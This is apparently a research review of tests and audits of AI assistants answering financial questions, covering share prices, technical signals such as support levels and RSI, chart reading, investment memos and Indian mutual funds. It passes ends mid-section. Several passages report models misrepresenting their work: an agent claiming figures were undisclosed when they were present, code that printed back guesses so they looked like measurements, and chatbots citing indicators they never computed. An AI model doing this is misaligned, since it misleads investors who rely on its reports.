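Scores were much lower on RT-QA, a test of rapidly changing facts that Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*. Its 320 questions are in Chinese, and only 42 concern finance or the economy. The rest cover subjects such as the weather, sports results and museum exhibitions. As in LiveSearch, each question comes with a program, which here opens a chosen website and extracts the answer while the model looks for it. An AI system wrote the programs and people checked them.

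In January 2026, eight models used web search and a page reader to answer the questions over six days. Their average scores ranged from 30.7 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 46.5 per cent for Doubao-Seed-1.8. Claude 4.5 scored 43.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 41.0. The paper gives no separate score for finance, so these scores don't show how often the models got share prices wrong.

Zhou and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 failed attempts. In 20 per cent of them, the model relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening the page. They think this explains why scores varied so much from day to day. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 30.1 to 41.6 per cent overnight, perhaps because the search engine happened to show more of the answers in its extracts. Extracts are risky for share prices because they may show the price from when the search engine last copied the page.

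Models also confused the current date with an earlier date mentioned in the question. One question identified a city by an event there in October 2025 and asked what exhibitions were starting at its museum "this month". It was January 2026, but the model searched for exhibitions in October. An investor could cause the same mistake by asking for the share price of "the company that bought its rival last October".

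With the same tools, Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 16.0 to 30.6 per cent as the researchers added instructions to work out the current date, convert words like "yesterday" into dates, and keep past dates separate from the present. Zhou and colleagues also warned the models not to confuse dates, but the evidence that this helped is weaker. On the questions most prone to this mistake, the models scored 40.4 per cent with the warning, compared with 40.2 per cent without it five days earlier.

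### Why the scores don't form a trend

| | Hu and colleagues, current figures only | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the models answered | August 2025 | January 2026 | September or October 2026 |
| Subject | Prices, indices and exchange rates | Twelve subjects, including finance | Financial figures, with the easiest types removed |
| Language | English and Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
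| What the models could use | Each product's own search, sometimes with financial data | Web search and a page reader | Web search and a page reader |
| Scores with search | 14.2% to 87.3% (global), 18.1% to 88.3% (Greater China) | 30.7% to 46.5% | 70.9% to 76.7% |

The best scores don't show whether models got better or worse at finding current information, because the questions, tools and marking changed along with the models. Read from left to right, the scores fall sharply and then partly recover, but if the 2025 test is left out, they rise rapidly.

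The choice of questions alone can greatly change a model's score. In the same month, Qwen3-235B scored 60.2 per cent on Hu and colleagues' global questions and 18.1 per cent on their Greater China questions. Five months later it scored 30.7 per cent in RT-QA. The model could therefore appear to have improved or got worse, depending on which earlier score is compared with the RT-QA result.

Removing easy questions also makes it harder to measure progress. If researchers keep dropping questions that all the models can answer, scores may stay near 75 per cent while the models get much better. Measuring a trend would require testing old and new models on the same questions, on the same days and with the same tools. LiveSearch's programs make that possible because they refresh the answers to a fixed set of questions.

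### Machine-written and low-quality pages

All three tests depend on what the search engine returns, and some of that is poor. Zhou and colleagues attributed 10 per cent of failures to the choice of source, such as preferring a blog to an official website. In the Walmart search, the three forecast pages had almost identical text, and one predicted that the price "could rise/fall to US$99.35" by the end of the month. These pages made up a third of the chatbot's sources.

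The evidence on machine-written pages in general is better than the evidence on those about shares. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. An AI-text detector flagged about 16 per cent of the distinct sources the four chatbots cited. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Graphite, a search-marketing firm, found that 18 per cent of articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-generated. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human-written articles in a check, so the true share may have been nearer 15 per cent.

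Searches about money may turn up more of these pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a study by Kakimov and colleagues of the AI summaries above Google's search results for "your money or your life" questions, a category that covers finance and health. The summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for each page's search ranking.

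Some articles about shares are written by AI. A summary of research by Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that studies digital technology in business, reports that trading volume rose by 15.6 per cent in the ten minutes after a human-written article appeared on an investor website and by 8.0 per cent after an AI-written one. Human readers apparently found the AI articles less informative, but a chatbot that quotes one may not indicate that AI wrote it.

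Fake news items have also appeared on pages that investors trust. PPC Land's *Fake earnings stories persist on Google Finance despite two 2026 spam updates* (2026) describes false items on the Google Finance pages for the advertising companies Criteo and Zeta Global. The items appeared to come from an Ethiopian government office that certifies documents. Clicking on them opened an invitation to a WhatsApp group for share tips. The profit figures in the headlines were consistent with what the companies had reported, so checking them would not have exposed the fraud.

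None of this research traces a wrong share price in a chatbot's answer to a machine-written page. The closest documented case is the bond-yield error in LiveSearch, where models copied a figure from a secondary website, and nothing suggests that AI wrote that page. Machine-written figures aren't necessarily wrong, and a program that copies prices from an exchange may well be more accurate than a journalist.

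## Tests of trends, support levels and other calculated signals

A chat assistant can copy a closing price from a web page, but it has to work out many of the other figures that investors ask about. Whether a share is in a downtrend or close to a support level depends on a series of past prices. The answer can be wrong because some of those prices are missing or out of date, or because the model makes a mistake in the calculation even though every price is right.

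### How traders calculate the signals

A trend is the general direction of a price over a stated period, and it has no standard formula. The simplest check compares the last price with the first. The result depends on the period, since a share can fall over a year but rise over its final week.

A moving average is the mean of the last N closing prices, recalculated every day:

moving average = (sum of the last N closes) / N

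A moving average smooths out daily jumps, and many traders read a price above its moving average as a sign of an upward trend. The formula has more than one version. *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* (2025) defines it as the plain mean of n prices. The version in *FinTradeBench* (2026), a set of test questions on financial reasoning, starts from the previous day's price and leaves out today's.

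The relative strength index (RSI) compares recent rises with recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100:

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + average gain / average loss)

If rises and falls are equally large, the RSI is 50. By convention, a value above 70 means "overbought" (the price has risen fast and may fall back) and a value below 30 means "oversold". Ntale (2026), in *AI Trading*, calculates the RSI from smoothed averages over the last 14 periods, while *FinTradeBench* lists plain averages. The two versions can give different values for the same share on the same day.

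Analysts have no agreed formula for a support level. *Support for Resistance* (Osler, 2000), a study of currency trading, lists several methods. Analysts may take a recent low, draw a line through several lows, assume that a price will give back 38.2, 50 or 61.8 per cent of its last rise, or pick a round number. Some also use what they know about customers' orders. The six firms in the study agreed on only about 30 per cent of the levels they could have had in common, even though Osler counted two dollar–yen levels as the same if they were within 0.05 yen.

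A support level has no single correct value, even when a computer calculates it. *DeepSupp* (Kriuk, Ng and Hossain, 2025) compared seven computer methods for finding support levels in large US shares. On one chart, a method using moving averages produced seven levels between about $135 and $143. Anyone who wants to check an assistant's answer therefore needs to know the rule behind it.

### A worked example

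The closing prices below are invented, and the rule is that the support level is the lowest close of the period.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close ($) | 52.00 | 51.20 | 49.60 | 48.40 | 49.80 | 51.00 | 50.20 | 47.80 | 46.60 | 47.40 |

The lowest close is $46.60, on day 9, so that is the support level. The share is now 80 cents above it.

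If the assistant's data stops at day 7, the lowest close it can find is $48.40, on day 4. It has applied the rule correctly, but the share has already fallen below that level. The mistake could be worse if the assistant also looks up the live price. If it compared its old level of $48.40 with today's $47.40, it would report that the share had fallen through its support, when the full series shows it above support. *Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part I* (2014) describes a common trading rule that treats such a fall as a signal to sell.

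Suppose the company splits its shares two for one before trading starts on day 11, and the share closes that day at $23.90. All the earlier prices must be halved, so the lowest of the last ten closes is $23.30. An assistant that misses both the split and the new price will answer $46.60, nearly twice what the share costs. An assistant that adds the new price without halving the old ones will answer $23.90, the current price, because day 11 now looks like the lowest day. This answer looks plausible and is only 60 cents too high.

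The same errors affect the other signals differently:

| Prices used | Lowest close | Average close | RSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of days 1 to 10 | $46.60 | $49.40 | 29.8 |
| Days 1 to 7 only | $48.40 | $50.31 | 37.1 |
| Days 2 to 11, adjusted for the split | $23.30 | $24.49 | 34.5 |
| Days 2 to 11, not adjusted | $23.90 | $46.59 | 10.0 |

(The RSI here uses plain averages of all the daily changes in each row.)

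The share barely counts as oversold with all ten prices and doesn't without the last three, so an investor who buys oversold shares would get the opposite advice. If the assistant ignores the split, the RSI drops to 10 because the formula treats the split as a one-day loss of $23.50.

A slightly different rule can also change the level. *Dynamical Models of Stock Prices* uses the lowest trough, where a trough is a price lower than the ones just before and after it. At the close on day 9, the lowest close was already $46.60, but the trough rule still gave $48.40 because the next price wasn't known yet. On day 10 both rules gave $46.60. Using closing prices adjusted for dividends, as Zapranis and Tsinaslanidis did in *Identifying and evaluating horizontal support and resistance levels* (2012), also moves the level.

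These tests check only whether the assistant calculated the signal correctly. Even if every price and calculation is right, investors may not start buying at $46.60.

### Tests of financial arithmetic

Rajpurohit and colleagues tested language models' arithmetic on eight types of financial problem, including percentage changes, profit margins and averages over three quarters. They told each model to reply with just the number and accepted answers within 0.1 or 1 per cent of the correct value.

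| | Problems | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 29% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 100 | 72% |
| gpt-5, with minimal reasoning | First 50 | 98% |
| Python | 100 | 100% |

Python, a programming language, was bound to score 100 per cent because the researchers used it to produce the answer key. The comparison between the models is more informative. Ministral got 74 per cent of the first 50 problems right, so they don't seem to have been much easier than the rest, and gpt-5's lead is probably real.

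Mistral-7B got every quarterly change, yearly change and gross margin wrong. It did best on earnings per share, getting 75 per cent right. It answered every problem with a number, so a reader couldn't tell the 71 wrong answers from the 29 right ones from the replies alone.

Some of the errors turned a fall into a rise. When a figure fell from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, a drop of 9.44 per cent, Mistral-7B answered +6.83 per cent. It also reported a yearly fall of 30.42 per cent as a rise of 31.48 per cent. Whenever Ministral got a change wrong, it had left out the minus sign, giving 11.30 instead of −11.30, for example. Leaving out the sign reverses the trend, so the share in the worked example, which fell by 8.8 per cent over the ten days, would appear to have risen by that amount.

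The test may exaggerate how often this would happen in a conversation. A model writing in full sentences might say that sales "fell by 11.30 per cent", which is correct without a minus sign. Mistral-7B's answers would still be wrong, because they also got the size of the change wrong.

gpt-5 made one mistake, giving the average of three quarters as 24.71 instead of 24.05. This happens to be the problem type closest to a technical signal, because a three-day moving average is the same calculation with prices in place of quarterly results. One error in 50 is too few to give a precise error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The test also says little about long series. Traders often use a 200-day moving average, and a model doing that in its head has far more numbers to add up.

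None of the problems involved share prices, and the model had the numbers it needed in all of them. An assistant asked for a 14-day RSI needs at least 15 closing prices and can't calculate it without looking them up. Spain's securities regulator has nevertheless found public chatbots citing indicators they had not computed.

### Tests of chart reading

Investors can also upload a picture of a price chart and ask what it shows. This is usually a candlestick chart, with one bar for each day. The thick part of the bar runs from the opening price to the closing price, and thin lines extend to the day's high and low.

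In *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about such charts, covering 138 types of task. At least two people worked out each answer, and a financial expert settled disagreements. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Kind of question | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Fin-Thinker |
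| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading one feature of the chart | 93.2 | 84.8 | 94.7 | 97.7 |
| Matching or comparing dates and panels | 38.4 | 41.7 | 27.9 | 51.8 |
| Recognising financial patterns | 32.6 | 21.1 | 26.4 | 47.8 |
| Combining several steps | 1.4 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| All questions | 40.1 | 36.6 | 33.2 | 53.2 |

The general-purpose models could usually tell which line was on top or what colour it was. They did much worse when they had to match a price to its date or count how often something had happened between two dates. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.5 got 4 out of 70 right and Claude got 1. One of these questions asks for the largest fall from a peak, the first day the price recovered, and whether trading volume that day was at least 1.2 times the average of the previous three days.

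Fin-Thinker is a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained to write code for cropping and measuring charts. It had an advantage because they also wrote the test and trained it on other examples of 77 of the task types. It still scored 50.5 per cent on the 61 types it had not trained on. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, so the newest assistants may do better than the models in the table.

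Several tasks are similar to finding a support level, such as giving the date of the lowest price in an interval. They are spread across different groups, so the group scores don't show how often a model finds the low. But some of the errors the researchers describe would produce a wrong level. One small model mistook a day's high, labelled on the chart, for the highest closing price. Mistaking a day's low for the lowest closing price in the same way would put a support level too low. Another model concluded from five dates on the axis that the chart covered five trading days. Claude placed a low point from the left side of one chart near the right edge, then reported that no upward crossing of the moving averages had followed it.

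The ability to run code did not help by itself. Qwen3.5-9B, the model from which the researchers built Fin-Thinker, scored 23.6 per cent when it answered directly and 20.0 per cent when it could run code, mainly because only about a tenth of its attempts ran successfully. DeepEyesV2, another open model, put its guesses for two dates into a program that simply printed them back. A user who saw the code might reasonably mistake those guesses for measurements.

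In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, Wang (2026), a mathematician at Texas Tech University, examined what models respond to when they predict a price from a chart. Wang points out that real charts are poorly suited to testing this. A breakout, in which the price closes above its recent range, usually follows a rise, so a model that recognizes breakouts would give nearly the same answers as one that predicts every rise will continue.

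Wang proves that even a large test can fail to distinguish between two models. If the models differ on only a fraction ε of charts, a test with m charts can misidentify the model with a probability of at least (1 − mε)/2. For example, if they differ on one chart in every thousand, a test of 500 charts can have an error rate of at least 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Wang therefore edited the charts. In one part of the test, the future was random, so the right answer was always a 50 per cent chance of a rise. All seven models tended to give a higher probability when the chart had been rising. GPT-5.3's average was 13 percentage points higher on the fifth of charts with the strongest upward trend than on the fifth with the weakest. The difference was 32 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

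Other charts came in pairs that differed only in a detail. For example, changing the last close and its trading volume turned a successful breakout into a failed one. The three open models gave exactly the same probability for both charts in 86 to 96 per cent of pairs. The four commercial models changed their answers more often, but only 36 to 46 per cent of those changes were in the direction implied by the trading rule. Their answers seem to have followed the direction of the last price move despite the low volume. A model that Wang trained for the task scored 91 per cent on the same pairs, so the charts did contain the necessary information.

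None of the models that ignored the edits stayed at 50 per cent when the chart was rising. This undermines the defence that they ignored the edits because candlestick patterns are worthless, since a model that treated the patterns as worthless should have stayed at 50 per cent there too.

Two other papers add less than their titles suggest. *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses charts at several time scales but tests forecasts, which can be right or wrong by luck. Ntale reports average accuracies of 66 to 81.5 per cent for recognising candlestick patterns but labels the results "Simulated / Illustrative Data", so they are not good evidence of what the models can do.

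No one appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that checks the support level a language model gives for a share against a stated rule. Researchers could easily run one by choosing a rule, giving some models the prices and others only the share's name, and using a few lines of code to compare the answers.

### Whether support levels predict anything

The best evidence that support levels have some predictive value comes from Osler's study of currencies. It covers the support levels and resistance levels (where traders expect a rise to stop) that six firms published for the mark, the yen and the pound against the dollar between January 1996 and March 1998. Osler counted a support level as reached when the exchange rate came within 0.01 per cent of it, and as holding if the rate was above it fifteen minutes later.

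The published levels held 60.8 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for arbitrary levels. This is a small advantage, about one extra bounce for every 22 times that the rate reached a level. It is unlikely to be chance, since published levels did better for every firm and every currency. However, in the second half of the period, when markets were less calm, the advantage was no longer statistically significant in half the cases. Levels on which several firms agreed were no more reliable than the others, and the firms couldn't tell which of their own levels were the strongest.

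One possible reason support levels work is that traders place orders there. Osler (2001) found that customers' currency orders cluster at round numbers, which analysts often choose as support levels.

There is less evidence for shares. *Memory effects in stock price dynamics* (2011) examined every trade in nine London shares during 2002. Prices bounced off support and resistance levels well over half the time, and more often if they had bounced there before. When the researchers shuffled the price changes into a random order, the rate dropped to about half. The sample is small, and the study covers movements within the day, which matter little to someone who plans to hold a share for years. Osler also cites earlier work by Brock and colleagues on a leading US share index, which found that prices tended to keep moving after they broke through a level, but that the profits might not cover trading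 costs.

The choice of rule also matters for support levels. Kriuk and colleagues measured how often a price recovered by at least 1 per cent after reaching a support level. Using past low points as support levels scored 0.60, their own machine-learning method 0.48 and the worst method 0.20. They didn't test arbitrary levels for comparison, so even 0.60 may be no better than chance.

*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) argues that most technical indicators are informative mainly when they change, for example when a price crosses its moving average, and that their value on a given day is much less informative. It also notes that simple rules using these indicators seem able to match some of the gains that researchers have reported for language models. If the review is right about changes, old data does more harm than the error in the support level suggests.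 In the worked example, the three missing days moved the support level by only $1.80, but the share fell through its previous low during those days.

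## Tests in which the model is given the correct data

When a model answers from memory or a web search, a wrong figure may come from a bad source. Researchers can rule this out by giving the model the correct documents or records and asking about their contents. Any remaining errors come from how the model uses this material. *FAITH* (2025), a test on financial tables, uses the term "intrinsic hallucination" for an answer that is unfaithful to the material supplied with the question.

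Most of these tests use company accounts or fund records instead of share prices. They still matter to someone deciding whether to buy a share, because advice on a share usually cites revenue, profit and growth as well as the price.

### Copying a number from a company report

The easiest task is to find one number on a page and copy it. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on 1,000 such questions, using the latest annual and quarterly reports of 45 large US companies. For 875 of the questions, the model received the page with the answer, an adjacent page and a random page. For the other 125, none of the pages contained the figure, so the right answer was "not found". The model had to give the number and quote the line it came from. A program then checked that the line was on the page and contained the number.

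The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7 per cent of the 875 questions correctly with a valid quotation, and the worst, OLMo-3-7B, answered 17.1 per cent. The ten models averaged 79.2 per cent on figures in the current period's main accounts, but only 41.4 per cent on figures in running text.

In total, the models gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. In 57 per cent of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, as when a model reports millions as thousands. In another 30 per cent, the model found the right line but took the number from the wrong column. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 2025. The line had four numbers, and the correct one was $3,145 million, but Qwen3.5-9B gave the number beside it, −$2,874 million. The quotation was genuine, so a user who looked it up would have found the number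 in it.

All ten models can run on a single consumer graphics card, and the assistants most people use are much larger. But other tests have found similar mistakes. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) describes systems that found the right table but read the wrong row, or found a passage about the right company but got the period wrong. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model given a company's annual report stated its revenue as $2,949 million, when the report gave $2,977 million. The model's figure was fabricated, but readers are unlikely to suspect it because it is within 1 per cent of the true one.

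Larger models seem to be good at plain copying. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, had models extract bond terms from prospectuses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.95 out of 5, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 4.11. However, the scores measure overall quality rather than error rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge.

### The investment memo study

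An investor may ask for a full write-up of a company instead of a single number. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write such memos on 30 companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. Each agent wrote one memo per company for each of the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025, making 1,440 memos in total. The agents were Codex running GPT-5.5, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash.

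For each memo, the researchers gave the agent the company's official report for the period, its earnings release and, where available, presentations and transcripts. They told it to use only these documents and to write 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures. They supplied no market prices and did not allow ratings or price targets, so the results don't cover share prices or recommendations to buy.

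A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same documents. It marked a claim as refuted only if the documents directly contradicted it for the same company, period and definition. Depending on the agent, 1.17 to 1.77 per cent of claims were refuted, but 36.94 to 41.11 per cent of memos contained at least one refuted claim.

The claims include some that nobody could check, such as a statement that the memo contains no price target. Excluding these raises Codex's rate from 1.77 to about 2.2 per cent, and the other three agents' rates to between 1.3 and 1.4 per cent.

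Most of each agent's refuted claims were wrong values, from 61 per cent for Codex to 88 per cent for DeepSeek. Codex also wrote in 132 cases that the company had not disclosed a figure when the figure was in the documents. Qwen did this twice and the other two agents never did. All four had the same instruction to write that a figure was "not disclosed" instead of guessing, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the difference.

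Luo and colleagues print one Codex memo in full, on the retailer Home Depot, and it contains seven refuted claims. Three of them say that the growth in comparable sales (roughly, sales at stores that were also open a year earlier) was not disclosed, although the earnings release gives it as 0.8 per cent. Two more repeat one wrong figure for sales per square foot, so the seven claims contain about four distinct mistakes. Phrases such as "400.4 million where disclosed" suggest that Codex may have filled in a template, which would repeat the result of one failed search in several places.

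The same memo contains an error that the checking program didn't count. Its section on the latest quarter gives total sales of $39.7 billion, followed by sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. The last three figures add up to $153.2 billion, close to the company's sales for the full year, so Codex evidently put annual figures into a quarterly summary. The program marked all three claims "partially verified" because one of the two numbers in each matched the documents. A reader could easily mistake the annual figures for quarterly sales.

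The true error rates could therefore be higher than the published ones. They could also be lower, since the program sometimes marks a correct claim as refuted. People reviewed 200 of the refuted claims and agreed with 188, so correcting for these mistakes would reduce the share of affected memos by only a few percentage points. For its check on claims marked "verified", the paper has placeholder letters where the results should be, so it doesn't show how many wrong claims the program passed.

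### Error rates per claim and per document

The two sets of percentages differ so much because a memo gives the agent about 50 chances to be wrong. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the probability that a memo with n claims contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, the probability that all n claims in an answer are right is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1 per cent, an answer with ten claims has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, one with 50 claims has a 39 per cent chance, and one with 100 claims has a 63 per cent chance. An agent would need an error rate of about one claim in a thousand for only one in twenty of its 50-claim memos to contain an error.

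Luo and colleagues give this formula as an illustration and don't use it to predict their results, because errors may cluster. Applying it to their data shows how much they do:

| | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Affected memos, by the formula | Affected memos, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
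| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

The formula's estimate is only a few points too high for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's errors must have been spread fairly evenly. The estimate is far too high for Codex. If Codex's 402 refuted claims had fallen at random, they would have affected about 243 of its 360 memos, but they were all in 133 memos, 25 of which had six or more. Repeated mistakes like the ones about Home Depot probably account for some of this clustering.

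Codex therefore has the highest error rate per claim but the lowest per memo. A Codex memo is slightly less likely to contain a mistake than a memo from any of the other three, but a figure picked at random from it is slightly more likely to be wrong.

Longer answers are more likely to contain a hallucination, even when the model's error rate per claim stays the same. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 230 real user requests. The agents fetched their own data, so this was not purely a test of how models use correct documents. A claim counted as hallucinated only if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had almost the same hallucination rate in two different programs, at 0.61 and 0.62 per cent of claims. In the first program it made about 82 claims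 per answer, and 31.3 per cent of answers contained a hallucination. In the second it made about 127 claims per answer, and 41.7 per cent of answers contained one.

If the error rate per claim is low enough, few answers contain a hallucination, even when each answer makes many claims. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 0.03 per cent and made about 32 claims per answer, and only two of its 230 answers contained a hallucination. This doesn't show that it is dozens of times more accurate than the agents that wrote the memos, because *AgenticFinBench* doesn't count errors that the agent copied from a source as hallucinations, and the questions were different.

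In one of the hallucinations, Kimi K3 told the user that shares in the toymaker Pop Mart were up 16.6 per cent for the year, though the same sentence correctly put them about 55 per cent below their peak. The model had retrieved a report that the shares were down 18 per cent for the year at HK$153.7, and a later closing price of HK$155.1. Together, these figures imply a fall of about 17 per cent, so the model probably had the right size of change but left out the minus sign, as Ministral did in the arithmetic tests.

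As with LiveSearch's scores, neither rate shows how much an error matters, since getting the direction of a share price move wrong counts the same as misstating sales per square foot.

### Real figures that answer a different question

A model can copy a figure accurately and still mislead the user if the question has more than one correct answer. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied this with Indian mutual funds in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*. Fund companies sell each fund in two plans that hold the same portfolio. Investors buy the Direct plan without a distributor, while the Regular plan's fees include a distributor's commission, so the returns differ.

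Over three years, the Direct plan of the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned 14.72 per cent a year and the Regular plan 13.97 per cent. On an investment of a million rupees, the difference is about 29,300 rupees. Someone who asks "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" hasn't said which plan they hold. If they hold the Regular plan and the assistant answers 14.72 per cent, the figure is for the wrong plan, but a check against the fund's records would still find it there.

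The four researchers all work for TIFIN, a financial technology company whose products include MyFi, an AI assistant for Indian investors. This gives them a commercial interest in the problem and in the controls they propose. They say their studies show how these failures arise but not how often, because they chose the questions and, in one study, picked models that had already failed.

The first study tested three older models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B) on questions about funds, with the data supplied as if a lookup tool had returned it. In one version, the data included every relevant figure, clearly labelled. In the other, it was a single, vaguely labelled figure that was not the one the question asked for. Across 14 questions in three wordings, the models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 in the first version and 96 out of 126 in the second.

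One question was how much money investors had added to Indian equity funds in a month, after withdrawals. The record contained only the category "Equity" and a field called "growth" with the value 84,955. This was the change in the total value of the funds, which also rises when share prices go up. GPT-4.1 reported it as the money added, a figure 2.9 times too large.

Another question was whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. All nine answers based on the single figure were yes, because the funds had returned 8.2 per cent and the index return in the record was 7.6 per cent. But that figure left out dividends. With dividends included, as India's regulator requires for such comparisons, the index had returned 8.9 per cent, so the funds had done worse.

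The comparison between 7 and 96 overstates the effect of labels alone, because the labelled data also contained the right answer, which was missing from the single record. A model given the single record could avoid an error only by asking the user or pointing out the problem. The marking was also strict. Some answers that correctly described what the figure measured were counted as wrong because they didn't mention the alternative. In the clearest failures, the question was fully precise but the model still attached the user's label to the wrong figure. This happened in 26 of 42 answers with the single record and in none with the labelled data.

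To separate the two effects, the researchers gave three small models the same single records with accurate field names. The number of wrongly labelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record was about something plainly different, such as another company or plan. It barely changed, from 59 to 57 out of 72, when the figure was closely related to the one in the question, as with the change in a fund's value and the money added to it. The models apparently followed the user's wording even when the field name contradicted it.

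Newer models were not all better. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 99 of the 126 questions wrong with the single vague figure, and three small open models did worse. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, got 38 wrong and usually asked the user or pointed out the gap. That is a large improvement, but it is still a 30 per cent error rate, on questions chosen to cause errors. Yadav and colleagues also tested automated judges on the answers and tried a prompt that made a model ask the user more often.

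The same problem could arise with share prices, since a field named "price" could hold any of several correct prices. In these experiments, most models used the user's term to describe whatever figure they had.

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ambiguous questions about American company accounts. One question asks for Meta's operating income, the profit from running the business before interest and tax. In 2023 this was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the division that includes Facebook and Instagram, because the rest of the company lost about $16 billion. When the researchers specified which figure they meant, five models answered between 90 and 95 per cent of such questions correctly. When the models had to find out by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions, they scored between 0 and 28.9 per cent.

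Models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity but then failed to use the reply to reach the right answer. The low scores are partly due to the test itself. People who attempted 50 of the questions got only 30 per cent right. The researchers also chose which reading counted as intended and which as the one a non-expert would assume. In the Meta example, they treated the division's profit as the obvious reading, although most people who ask about Meta's operating income probably mean the whole company's.

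### Column order and tax rules

The second mutual-fund study gave 11 current models real price records for ten funds. The Direct and Regular plans appeared side by side in clearly labelled columns, and the study varied which came first. When the question didn't specify a plan, most models gave both returns. In 130 of the 145 answers that showed both, the model gave the return for the first column's plan first. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in the answer in 61 of 84 pairs.

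Listing one correct, labelled figure before another is a mild fault, and the study didn't test whether readers act on the first figure they see. In one model, though, the order seems to have affected the content too. Grok 4.7 called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 out of 10 answers when it listed that plan first, but never when it listed it second.

Several questions came from an investor who had been "investing since 2021" but didn't say whether they had put in one sum or paid in every month. The two have different returns, because money paid in last year has had less time to grow. In all 81 answers where a model picked one without telling the user, it assumed a single sum. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always made clear what the question had left open.

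The third study tested whether a model would look up facts about the investor and use the current tax rules. In one case, an investor living outside India wanted to sell a holding worth 552,835 rupees, including a gain of 52,835. Indian law requires the fund company to withhold 31.2 per cent of a non-resident's gain, so the investor would receive about 536,350 rupees. A resident would receive the full amount at the time of sale. The model could request the investor's profile, which showed where they lived.

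Across this case and a second one, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up this fact in only 2 of 10 runs. When the software required the fact, the model looked it up in all 10. In another version, the model looked up the investor's status in all 15 runs but still repeated a calculator's figure for a resident in 14 of them.

The second case concerned the tax on a gain from a fund that invests in shares. In July 2024, India raised the tax rate on such gains from 10 to 12.5 per cent and also raised the tax-free allowance. GPT-4.1 had access to the purchase details, the current price and the investor's other gains, but its training data ended before the change. It applied the old rule and calculated a tax of 23,516 rupees instead of 26,145. When the researchers added the current rule to the prompt, the model got the tax right in all five runs, compared with none of five without it.

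The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 for this study because both had failed in trial runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the investor's details without being prompted and answered both cases correctly in all 20 runs.

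## Audits of public chatbots by a regulator, a consumer group and others

A public chatbot's answer can combine errors from several sources. The chatbot may take an old share price from its training data, find last year's profit on a web page and then divide one by the other incorrectly. An auditor sees only the combined result. Most audits of financial advice cover pensions, tax and savings instead of shares, so it matters a great deal what their percentages measure.

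### The Spanish regulator's trial

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) is the audit most relevant to shares. Its authors work for the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, but published it under their own names. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity which shares in the Ibex 35, an index of 35 large Spanish companies, would beat the index over the next month. They started a new conversation each time and told the chatbots to give every share a score from 0 to 1.

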